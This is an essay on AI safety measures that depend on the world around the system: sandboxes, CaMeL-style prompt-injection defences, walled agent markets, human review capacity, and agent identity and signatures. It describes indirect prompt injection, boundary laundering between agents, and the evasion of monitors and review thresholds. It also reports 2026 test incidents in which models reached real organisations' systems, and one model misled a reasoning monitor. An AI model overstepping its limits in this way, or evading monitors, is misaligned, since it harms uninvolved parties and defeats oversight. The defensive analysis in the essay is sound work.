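# AI Safety Proposals That Depend on Changing the World Around the System

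## How a safety measure comes to depend on its surroundings

A dishwasher can clean dishes without understanding them because its makers enclosed a simple mechanism in a waterproof box and its owners load the plates the way the racks require. Many proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe likewise work only if something outside the AI changes too. The proposed changes include companies closing off networks, AI programs carrying identification, people proving that they are human, computer chips reporting their location, and governments inspecting research. Some of these changes impose almost no burden. Others reduce anonymity, privacy or the freedom to do certain kinds of work, sometimes for people who never chose to use the AI.

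### Fitting the world to the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of adaptation enveloping. In robotics, an "envelope" is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the term to any environment that people fit to a machine's limits. Enveloping used to happen only inside appliances and factories, but Floridi claimed that it had spread to homes, offices and streets.

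*What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) explains why it helps to adapt the environment to the machine, which Floridi calls enveloping. The paper rates tasks on two scales: complexity, the amount of computation a task takes in steps and memory, and difficulty, the amount of skill it takes. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, washing dishes is complex but easy, and ironing a shirt is both complex and difficult. Machines handle complexity far better than difficulty, so engineers benefit from changing the environment in ways that make a task require more computation and less skill. For its self-lacing shoes, released in 2016, Nike put a sensor, a battery, a motor and a system of cables into each shoe, so no robot had to learn to tie a bow. Floridi notes that the more capable a machine is, the less enveloping it needs.

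In 2011, Floridi had already seen a risk that people might end up adjusting to their technologies because that was the best way, or the only way, to make things work. For the owner of a dishwasher, the adjustment is trivial, and anyone who dislikes it can wash dishes by hand. In *Enveloping the World*, he pointed to financial markets and online commerce, where data are sometimes available only in machine-readable form and software acts on them in fractions of a second. People there cannot go back to doing the work by hand.

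### From a machine that works to a machine people should accept

Floridi used enveloping to explain when a machine will succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turned it into a test of when a machine is acceptable. He started from the opacity of machine learning, where nobody can give the specific reasons behind a particular output. He thought the common demand for explainable systems was often mistaken, since some systems are useful precisely because they don't work the way people do. If software spots malignant moles better than dermatologists, the lack of an explanation should not count against it. He proposed accepting the opacity and constraining the place where the system operates.

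That requires knowing the training data, the inputs, the outputs, the function, and the boundaries within which the machine will run. Robbins tried the test on Cortis, software that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest and outputs either true or false. A correct alarm may save a life, while a false alarm sends out an ambulance unnecessarily. A correct "false" changes nothing, and Robbins argued that a missed cardiac arrest leaves the caller where they would have been without the machine. Anyone can weigh these four outcomes without knowing how the software reaches its answer.

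A system's outputs have to be harmless if nobody can limit its inputs. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could take in live camera feeds from all over the world and would still only output legal moves. When a system's outputs are dangerous, safety has to come from its surroundings. On Robbins's account, a gun-carrying drone might be acceptable if it fires only on a user's instruction and stays in a bulletproof room.

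Robbins acknowledged that a full envelope for driverless cars would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road. Because envelopes can themselves be unethical, he argued, society should know what envelope a machine needs before the machine arrives, while people can still refuse it. He concluded that if the envelope is too hard to build, deploying the machine would be wrong.

Robbins excluded general AI, with its many tasks and unlimited inputs, because it was not even on the horizon. That exclusion is now outdated. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying or running code, accept almost any instruction and can produce a huge range of outputs, so nobody can fill in Robbins's list for them. Taken strictly, his test would rule out general agents. The alternative is to put the envelope around what an agent's actions can reach and how everyone else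 deals with it.

### Driver training and traffic lights

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes that second route. It distinguishes interventions on the AI system itself, such as training it to follow instructions or filtering its training data, from agent infrastructure, meaning the technical systems and shared protocols outside it. The paper draws an analogy to traffic, where driver training is a system-level measure and traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. Similarly, in health care, medication and exercise are system-level measures, while hospitals and parks are infrastructure.

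They see infrastructure as an addition to training. They argue that training one agent well doesn't determine how agents from many different makers will deal with each other and with people, and that developers still struggle to make models resist deliberate manipulation. A firm thinking of handing its purchasing to an agent may therefore want further assurance, such as insurance or a named person who is responsible for what the agent does.

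The analogy also shows that a safety measure can affect people other than those who create the risk, a point Chan and colleagues leave mostly implicit. Driver training involves only drivers, but pedestrians must also obey traffic lights, and speed cameras monitor careful drivers too. An environmental prerequisite is a condition that people, institutions or infrastructure outside an AI system must meet for a safety measure to work. The people who have to meet it are often not the people who wanted the AI.

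Safety measures outside the AI differ in how much they depend on adoption by others. A company can set up a system for reviewing and rejecting its own agents' actions and benefit even if no other company does the same, but an identifier for agents is useless until other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues draw this distinction and suggest that anyone short of resources might start with the tools that don't need wide adoption.

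### Legibility, and what it did to the forest

To recognise agents, people or chips, somebody must be able to tell them apart. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "legibility" for how easily an authority or a machine can identify, record and compare people, things or activities. He gives a short account of it in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), where the best example is the planned forest.

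In the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. Foresters defined five classes of tree by size, estimated the timber in each with the geometry of cones, counted the trees in a sample plot and drew up tables of growth. Up to this point they had only measured the forest, but then they replanted it to suit the tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows. In *Letters Department*, the political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) picks out this step in Scott's work generally, observing that planners reshape the social world, and sometimes break it, to make it more knowable.

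The new forest did what its designers wanted. Crews could work it by a few simple rules, and for nearly a century it gave steady yields at low cost. The tables left out the fodder, thatch, fruit, kindling and medicines that local people took from the old forest, and the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and birds that maintained the soil. According to Scott, growth fell steeply once the trees had used up the soil the old forest had left, and foresters had to spend heavily on fertiliser and pesticide.

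Later research on spruce supports Scott about fragility and adds a cause that his essay does not discuss, a warming climate. A simplification can work well for generations and then fail when conditions shift. *Norway spruce at the trailing edge* reports that Europe has between 5.7 and 7.3 million hectares of pure spruce at the edge of the tree's natural range or beyond it, and that spruce spread because its timber is valuable and it is relatively easy to manage. *Contrasting vulnerability of monospecific and species-diverse forests* reports that warming considerably widens the gap in vulnerability between single-species forests and forests managed for diversity, and that methods which once kept spruce stands going are losing their effect.

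Legibility can still be useful. In an example from Scott's own essay, a driver is bleeding beside what locals call the Durham Road. Several roads in that part of Connecticut have that name, but the ambulance finds the right one because the state has numbered it Route 77.

The economist Brad DeLong took the point much further in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010). In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers and using them to intimidate tenants. One tenant, Anoup, wrote to his landlord as a slave would write to a master, though he was legally free. Justinian could not protect him because he could not see what was happening on the estates. If the landlord is replaced by a fraudster with a thousand anonymous AI agents, DeLong's argument becomes the case for making agents carry identification. But the landlord had also headed Justinian's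 bureaucracy, so better records would have gone to the same man who was hiring the soldiers.

### "Safe if"

Under each of these proposals, the AI is safe if its surroundings meet a condition E. For the drone, E is the bulletproof room. For an agent that carries identification, E includes a body that issues the identifiers, as well as websites, firms and other agents that check them.

A proof or a test of the whole conditional is no evidence that E holds. The two have to be multiplied out:

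P(harm) = P(harm | E) × P(E) + P(harm | not E) × P(not E)

As a hypothetical example, a system might have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm when its surroundings are as the safety measure requires, and a 20% chance when they are not. If the surroundings meet the requirement 95% of the time, the overall chance of harm is about 1.1%, eleven times what a developer would measure by testing the system only in those surroundings. Nearly all the risk comes from the other 5% of cases, so improving the AI's behaviour in the required surroundings would hardly reduce it.

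A claim of this form also does not establish that E is necessary. "Safe if every user proves their identity" and "safe if the agent can't send money" can both be true. Anyone who wants to impose the more burdensome condition needs to show that the easier one would not be enough.

E is easy to miss when it looks like an engineering detail. Chan and colleagues mention that a website could steer agents towards their own interface by putting rate limits on the ordinary one. The limit is a single number in a specification, but it may restrict people who work fast. E is also easy to miss when it is a human habit that nobody wrote down. Robbins argues that a missed cardiac arrest leaves the caller no worse off than before, which assumes that the person taking the call still listens as carefully as ever. If operators start to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, the assumption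 fails, and the five things on his list would not reveal it. Floridi thinks such changes mostly go unnoticed, with people enveloping the world for decades "invisibly and without fully realising it".

Still, researchers have been open about E. Robbins spells out what his envelope for cars would forbid. Chan and colleagues say that some of their tools depend on widespread adoption, and they warn that tying agents to legal identities could reduce anonymity, hinder whistleblowing and endanger people's safety. Someone who read a product announcement instead of the papers might not learn about these conditions.

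### Incompetence and mistrust

Some prerequisites make up for what an AI can't do. A road sign that broadcasts a radio signal helps a car whose cameras fail in fog, but the car no longer needs the signal once its cameras are good enough. This is Floridi's trade-off, and it suggests that such prerequisites may become unnecessary as AI improves.

Other measures make up for a lack of trust. A licence plate lets somebody find the driver afterwards, and a skilled driver needs one as much as a poor one does. Linking an agent's phone calls to the person who controls it serves the same purpose. A more convincing agent would be better at fraud, which strengthens the case for knowing whose it is. The need for such measures may grow as systems become more capable. It could shrink if researchers found reliable ways to verify what a system will do, but greater skill alone won't remove it.

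A quick test is whether a perfectly competent machine would still need the arrangement. Sometimes the answer changes over time for the same measure. Chan and colleagues (2025) expected agents to use a separate interface readily because they were clumsy with websites designed for people. They added that agents might soon overcome this difficulty, so encouraging the separate interface could be "time-sensitive". Once agents can manage ordinary websites, convenience is no longer a reason to use the separate interface. Anyone who still wants the separation for safety has to find another incentive or make it compulsory.

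### Four things a prerequisite can demand

A prerequisite can involve enclosure, identification, monitoring or prohibition. Enclosure puts a barrier between the AI and everything it might damage, as the bulletproof room does. Identification attaches a name or number to an agent, a person or a chip, which usually reduces anonymity. Monitoring means watching what happens and keeping a record, which reduces privacy, including that of people who have done nothing wrong. Prohibition, the bluntest of the four, bars certain people from doing certain things, or from doing them in certain places.

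In practice, one demand on the surroundings tends to lead to another. Robbins suggests that a robot with rotating blades and swinging hammers could be acceptable inside a protected arena, fighting other robots on television. The arena keeps spectators safe only while the rules forbid them to climb in and somebody watches the fence.

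## Sandboxes for single agents and for whole markets of agents

A sandbox is an enclosed environment where a program can act but can reach the outside only through set channels. Programmers used sandboxes to run code they didn't trust long before there were AI agents. Putting a single agent in a sandbox requires almost nothing of other people. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a sandbox around a whole market of agents, which would require a great deal of everyone who wanted to trade there.

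### One agent in a box

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a fault in its billing software. An engineer first decides which files the agent can access, then puts a copy of the billing code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, it damages only the copy. The engineer leaves out customer records and passwords so that the agent can't leak them.

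The engineer next blocks all of the machine's network connections, then reopens the few that the job needs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written partly for outside organisations that test the hacking skills of its Claude models, describes a very strict version. By default, those tests should have no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.

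Few ordinary jobs are possible under those rules. A coding agent has to download software libraries and look things up, so the engineer writes a list of permitted destinations, and a program at the network boundary blocks all others. The list should cover actions as well as addresses, because an agent allowed to read documentation on a site that accepts uploads could also send the company's data there.

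The last restriction is that a person must approve the repair before it goes into the live billing system. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, looked at 22 agent systems and described designs in which users write their own rules about when the agent must ask. They worried that an agent might nudge its user towards saying yes. They also doubted that a user who only has to watch will stay attentive, since drivers of self-steering Teslas can be distracted even with their hands on the wheel.

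Many of these systems show the user that the agent is in a sandbox, but few show what Feng and colleagues call sandbox health, such as the sandbox's age and whether anything seems to have leaked out of it. Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with sandbox health because developers have little commercial reason to add it unprompted. They admit that a bad measure would make a broken sandbox look healthy.

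The company can impose all four restrictions by itself. It bears the delays and the lost convenience, and nobody outside the company has to register, redesign a website or prove anything.

### Keeping commands apart from data

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but not whose instructions it follows. If a billing agent reads customers' emails, anyone can email it an instruction to forward the customer list. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the sandbox permits sending email, an agent that follows the instruction can send out the list without breaking the sandbox's rules.

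Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Training a model to ignore instructions in that material helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a structural fix in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 suggestion to split the agent between two language models.

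A user might ask an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. One model, the planner, sees only the request and writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague. It finishes the program before anything opens the notes. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter also tags the values it handles and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. A hostile sentence in the notes can still spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the notes to a stranger, because the planner never sees the notes.

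The policy is meant to limit the damage that a tampered value can still do. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, for example, an attacker might plant a different address there. A policy can stop the program from sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator assigns jobs to specialists. They tested five language models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in every agent. For GPT-4.1, the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

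The agents also completed fewer tasks on a separate set of 112 industrial tasks with no attacks. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that opens the notes and finds a reference to a second document can fetch it, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that.

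Peters-Gill and colleagues measured those losses with CaMeL running without any policies, so the 21.6-point drop comes from protecting the plan alone. Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's task success on a banking benchmark. The benefit is also harder to see in newer models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the tests without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the defence is unnecessary, because attackers who could adapt beat every leading model in a large public competition. A company facing determined attackers therefore has more reason to use CaMeL than the tests suggest.

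CaMeL also depends on toolmakers to document what their tools return. The planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it has to know in advance, for example, whether a calendar tool returns a list of events or a block of text, and what the start time field is called. The standard tool descriptions in both benchmarks omitted this information. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full specification to every tool, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done, and they consider this a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a benchmark with a fixed set of tools. Outside benchmarks, thousands of toolmakers would each have to write a specification and correct it whenever their tool changed. The need for these specifications is an environmental prerequisite, but a mild one, since better documentation hardly restricts anyone's freedom.

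Policies need actions with a clear meaning, as well as documentation. Software can check the recipient and content of a "send email" action, for example. But an agent that operates a screen clicks at a pair of coordinates, and the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is underneath. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to such agents without using policies. Its planner writes a branch for each screen that might plausibly appear, and its plans average 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for agents with ordinary tools. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's headline figure, 57% of the original performance, is based on five attempts and assumes that somebody can pick out the plan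 that works.

Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own system. They hid a fake cookie pop-up in an advertisement, and the agent followed a branch that the planner had written for real pop-ups, which took it to the attacker's website without any change to the plan. Checking the screen against the page's code, or against another model, did not reliably prevent the attack.

Teams of agents have a weakness of their own, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinator passed a summary to another agent to send to a colleague named Julie. All three ran CaMeL. But the coordinator put the summary inside its instruction, so the last agent's planner treated a malicious sentence from the database as part of its instructions, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider as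 well as to Julie. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced successful attacks to zero, but lowered task success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points. *SPA* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that keep information between requests, where a planted instruction could otherwise stay in storage until a later job. It keeps the labels on stored data attached from one request to the next.

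All of this depends on every agent in the chain preserving the labels. A company can require that of its own agents, but it can't inspect a supplier's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that as agents start dealing with other organisations' agents, the available controls shift from measures the deploying company can apply itself to shared rules and public infrastructure.

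### A market behind a wall

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade and negotiate with one another on such a scale that they form their own economic layer. The DeepMind group calls this a sandbox economy. It can be designed deliberately or emerge on its own, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. Without intervention, the group expects an accidental and highly permeable sandbox economy, which in practice means agents joining the human economy.

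Proponents want a stronger barrier between agent markets and the real economy mainly because agents can act so quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs far simpler than today's agents are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. A similar crash among agents could spread into the real economy. One possible buffer is a special currency for agents, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money.

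No single firm can decide how permeable the boundary will be, because that depends on what everyone does. A company that keeps its agents inside the boundary gains little protection from a crash if its competitors' agents trade outside, and it may lose business to those competitors. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem and think it makes the accidental version more likely.

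In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) went on to specify the sandbox's boundary. They suspect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents that pass work to one another. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this kind of AGI, so they want safety built into the market as well as the agents.

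A small importer, for example, might send an agent into this market to arrange shipping. To enter, the agent needs a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and so does any agent it creates. Once inside, it can't browse the web and gets outside information only through vetted gateways. A person is supposed to check payments, code and messages before they affect anything real. For high-stakes work, the agent may first have to put down a deposit, which the importer loses if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.

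The market records agents' transactions and decisions in a log whose entries are mathematically chained together, so nobody can quietly change an old one. Circuit breakers respond to signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions. They might start by raising fees or slowing down a few busy agents, and as a last resort they pause all non-essential activity in the market. Capability caps let the system quarantine an agent and ration its resources if it takes over too much computing power, creates new agents too quickly or suddenly does much better on test tasks. The last trigger is odd for a market, where traders normally succeed by getting better at the job. It makes sense only if a sudden leap in ability is itself the danger, as it would be in a patchwork turning into AGI.

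The proposal from Tomašev and colleagues has no trial results to compare with CaMeL's, and they acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. They layer safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which they say works if the failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet in a single market, because the identity register, the log and the circuit breakers might all run on the same operator's infrastructure, and one break-in could disable them together.

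### The leakage problem

A market sealed off from the real world would be safe but useless, because its agents couldn't do things like pay a real shipping company to deliver goods. But an agent that can pay a shipping company can also pay a fraudster. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it affects the real world, and every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. These channels matter more than the barrier around the market, and someone has to monitor what passes through them.

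Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could keep up, and rough arithmetic supports them. If agents sent a million actions a day through the gates and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours a day. That would require over 1,000 people working eight hours without a break, or nearly 1,500 if the market ran all week and the reviewers worked five days. A million actions a day isn't many, since ten million people would generate that number if each had an agent that did something consequential once every ten days.

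If the operator has reviewers check one action in a thousand, a single person can do the job in a day. But each harmful action has a 99.9% chance of getting through unseen. If there is one a day, the reviewer will take 1,000 days on average, or nearly three years, to see the first. About 700 harmful actions have to go through before there is a 50% chance that the reviewer has seen one. Random checks are a good way to measure common faults, but they are close to useless against the rare disaster that the sandbox was meant to prevent, partly because they happen after the action has been taken.

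A sensible operator could hold every payment above a certain size and use software to flag suspicious actions, rather than choose actions to review at random. If the software flagged 1% of a million actions, ten or eleven people could review the flagged ones. Safety would then depend on the software being right about the other 990,000, and a capable agent could learn to stay just below the thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to be hidden and changeable, as in a financial audit.

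The reviewer also has to understand what is on the screen. Thirty seconds may be enough to check a payee's name, but not to discover that the payment is one of 400 that together corner a market. Agents that write for other agents have no particular need to make their messages understandable to people. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include communication between agents that gradually becomes unintelligible to people, and coordination through concealed messages. If agents largely built the market, they might also have created its tools, its trading customs and many of the other traders.

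A tamper-proof log would not solve this, because it shows only that nobody has altered the record, and people may still be unable to follow it. Scott's foresters replanted the forest so that officials could count it, whereas the agents would shape this market themselves. Tomašev and colleagues call for forensic software that turns raw logs into readable diagrams of what went wrong. Operators could also make agents trade in plain language or on fixed forms, though the market would then lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

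### Tests that were not sealed

Monitoring the exits from a sandbox is only worthwhile if people know where all the exits are. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

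These models did not need to break out of anything because their internet connection was open. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and said neither company had known the connection was open. In the most serious case, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. One of the three organisations was a security company that had no part in the exercise and was unknown to the model. Anthropic reached two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

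In the "safe if E" notation, E was the absence of any route to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure what they could do without them, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. Confidence in E led Anthropic to remove the protections that would have mattered if E was false, which is part of why the chance of harm without E was high.

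A month later, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It didn't give the sample's size. If it had reviewed one transcript in a thousand, the chance of including at least one of the six runs would have been about 0.6%.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The company then had software scan about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Human reviewers would have needed about 77,000 hours to spend 30 seconds on each flagged transcript, and 30 seconds is little time to review an incident run, which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

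In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In its September assessment, it revised this explanation, concluding that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the false assumption was only part of the failure, since a better-behaved model would have stopped. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that in both companies' incidents the models seemed focused on completing their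 tests, with no sign of independent goals. Sandboxes therefore have to contain models that pursue an assigned task too single-mindedly, as well as malicious ones.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that its environment was simulated misled the monitor. This is a problem for proposals that rely on AI reviewers to control access to a market. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour.

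Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, to have the model look for holes under close supervision, and to monitor each run so they can stop it. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies even if the engineers are wrong about the network. These steps would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection. OpenAI's case is harder, because its sandbox was sealed at the start and the models found a flaw that a routine check of the settings would not have shown.

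### Who pays for the wall

Sealing off a test costs the laboratory some money and makes the test somewhat less realistic. It is hard to see a civil-liberties objection to sealing such tests properly, since the 2026 incidents harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. Walling off a market is different because much of the burden falls on people who are not running dangerous experiments.

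One loss is access to the open web, because an agent that gets its information through vetted gateways sees only what the vetters have approved. A large retailer will have staff to apply for approval, but a village newsletter or a one-person shop may not, and being left out will hurt them more as more people search and shop through agents. Vetting does remove some of the pages that attackers have filled with hostile instructions, but it also gives the vetters control over what information agents can get.

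The certificates, deposits and insurance that *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes would also make tinkering harder. A company with a compliance department can manage them, but a student who writes an agent over a weekend probably can't, and many useful programs have started that way. Tomašev and colleagues say disclosure rules should be lighter for small innovators, but they don't exempt anyone from the identity requirement.

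That requirement means nobody can enter the market without registering. Someone looking for a lawyer for a dispute with their employer, or for treatment for an embarrassing illness, may have a good reason not to attach their legal name to the search. Showing other traders only a pseudonym would help, but the register would still link it to a person. The tamper-proof log makes this worse because it prevents innocent customers, as well as fraudsters, from erasing their transactions.

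Using the wall only where it is most needed would reduce these drawbacks. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that permeability will probably vary by sector, with high-risk sectors first testing agents in a sealed sandbox and low-risk ones perhaps skipping that step. Automated share trading has already produced a flash crash, so the case for a wall is much stronger there than in restaurant bookings.

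Even in a narrow market, whoever runs the gateway has great power, because they decide who gets in, which sources agents can use and what counts as suspicious. *Distributional AGI Safety* would let the operator automatically revoke an agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its whole history for investigation. Because the triggers are secret, the importer whose shipping agent suddenly stops working may never learn what it did wrong. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could take over these controls and use them against others. They want several independent overseers and governors who "remain accountable and incorruptible", but they leave open how to get them. A right to appeal to a human reviewer, who would have to give reasons within a few days, would remove some of the unfairness without publishing the triggers in advance, though it would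 add to the reviewers' workload.

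## Signed agents and separate channels for machine traffic

Most agents shop, book and search on ordinary websites whose owners know nothing about them, and few will ever work inside a walled market. An owner who wants to admit useful agents and block those run by fraudsters needs a way to tell them apart. Chan and colleagues propose four tools that would help: identity binding, agent IDs, certification and agent channels. Some websites already use Web Bot Auth, a simpler related protocol.

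### Naming the person and naming the agent

Identity binding means linking an agent or its actions to a legally identifiable person or company. Someone first authenticates the identity, then attaches it to the agent. The main purpose is accountability. When agents are anonymous, one person can pose as thousands, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who generated music with software, streamed it from fake accounts and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Binding can also help honest users, because a business may be more willing to contract with an agent if it knows whom to sue.

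The name of the person responsible for an agent doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers hand over customers' details in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also confirm that a real person is responsible without revealing who.

Even so, somebody has to collect and store the names, and attackers might steal them. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding won't suit every use of agents, because it puts anonymity and whistleblowing at risk. Suppose a nurse uses an agent to find out how to report falsified hospital records. The hospital can't see the nurse's name, but the nurse has to trust that nobody will hack the intermediary and that no court will order it to reveal the name. The paper leaves open who may ask for the name and on what grounds, which is the question that matters most to the nurse.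 A professional fraudster, however, can avoid giving their own name by paying somebody else to register.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, like the tail number on an aircraft. Two people can run the same model for different purposes, so it helps to tell the copies apart. If an agent divides a harmful job among several sub-agents, an ID could link what each sub-agent does to the agent that created it. Existing login tokens can't do this because each one works with a single service, and internet addresses are unreliable because they change and people share them.

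An ID helps both investigators and attackers follow an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked activity logs to identify valuable agents and the websites they visit often, and so learn where to plant prompt injections. Attackers could also steal the IDs.

### Certificates and the TRUSTe seal

A certificate is a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without asking, or whether it deletes confidential information after using it. If businesses prefer to deal with certified agents, developers have a reason to build agents that qualify.

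Some of the most useful claims a certificate could make about an agent may be impossible to check. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, so a certificate promising that it never will would create a false sense of security. Checking other claims would mean reading the agent's past interactions, which would reduce its user's privacy. A certificate can also go out of date while the agent is still running.

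Certifiers themselves can be useless. The company TRUSTe, later TrustArc, gave websites a seal for their privacy practices and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but Chan and colleagues report that it often made no checks. They also cite evidence that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. This is adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a site that people already trust does, so if the checks are weak, dubious sites have the most reason to apply.

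The same thing could easily happen with agents. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing the certifiers and making them disclose how they work. In some cases a customer can avoid the problem by checking an agent's work rather than the agent itself. For example, someone who doesn't know how reliable a coding agent is can still test its code.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which service sent it a request. Websites have long relied on the user agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself, and on the internet address the request comes from. Both are weaker evidence, because any program can copy another's user agent string, and cloud companies rent addresses to many customers and reassign them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes using cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles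 and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

Suppose a travel company's agent wants room prices from a hotel's website. The company begins by generating a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a reserved location on its own web domain. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them:

signature = Sign(private key, m)

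Verify(public key, m, signature) = true or false

Here m is the text that the signature covers. If anyone changes m, the check fails.

The agent then sends its request with three extra header fields, which are lines of information that accompany a web request:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the address where the travel company publishes its keys.
- **Signature-Input** lists what the signature covers, which must include the hotel's domain and the Signature-Agent entry. It also gives the times when the signature was created and when it expires, a fingerprint of the public key, and a tag marking it as Web Bot Auth.
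- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

The hotel's server fetches the directory, finds the key that matches the fingerprint and uses it to check the signature. It can store the key to avoid fetching the directory for every request. The hotel can then use the directory's address to identify the travel company's requests and count, limit, allow or block them.

Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and the one in their sample request lasts just over three. The limit matters because the minimum signature covers the hotel's domain but not the page or the content of the request. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same hotel. An agent can reduce this risk by signing more of the request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests an expiry of about a minute because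 it doesn't check for reused signatures.

Stolen keys are a bigger problem because the protocol has no way to revoke them. The travel company can delete the public key from its directory, but any website that has stored a copy will accept the thief's requests until it refreshes that copy. The sample directory allows websites to keep their copies for 24 hours. A short expiry on signatures doesn't help, because a thief with the private key can sign new requests.

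### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, that the agent is harmless, or that its user authorised the request. A fraudster can set up a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures, then get another domain if websites block the first. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

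So signatures are better for building trust than for punishing abuse. A travel company that has behaved well at one address for five years has a reputation to lose, but someone starting out at a new address doesn't. To get much protection from fraud, a website has to be wary of newcomers, including honest ones.

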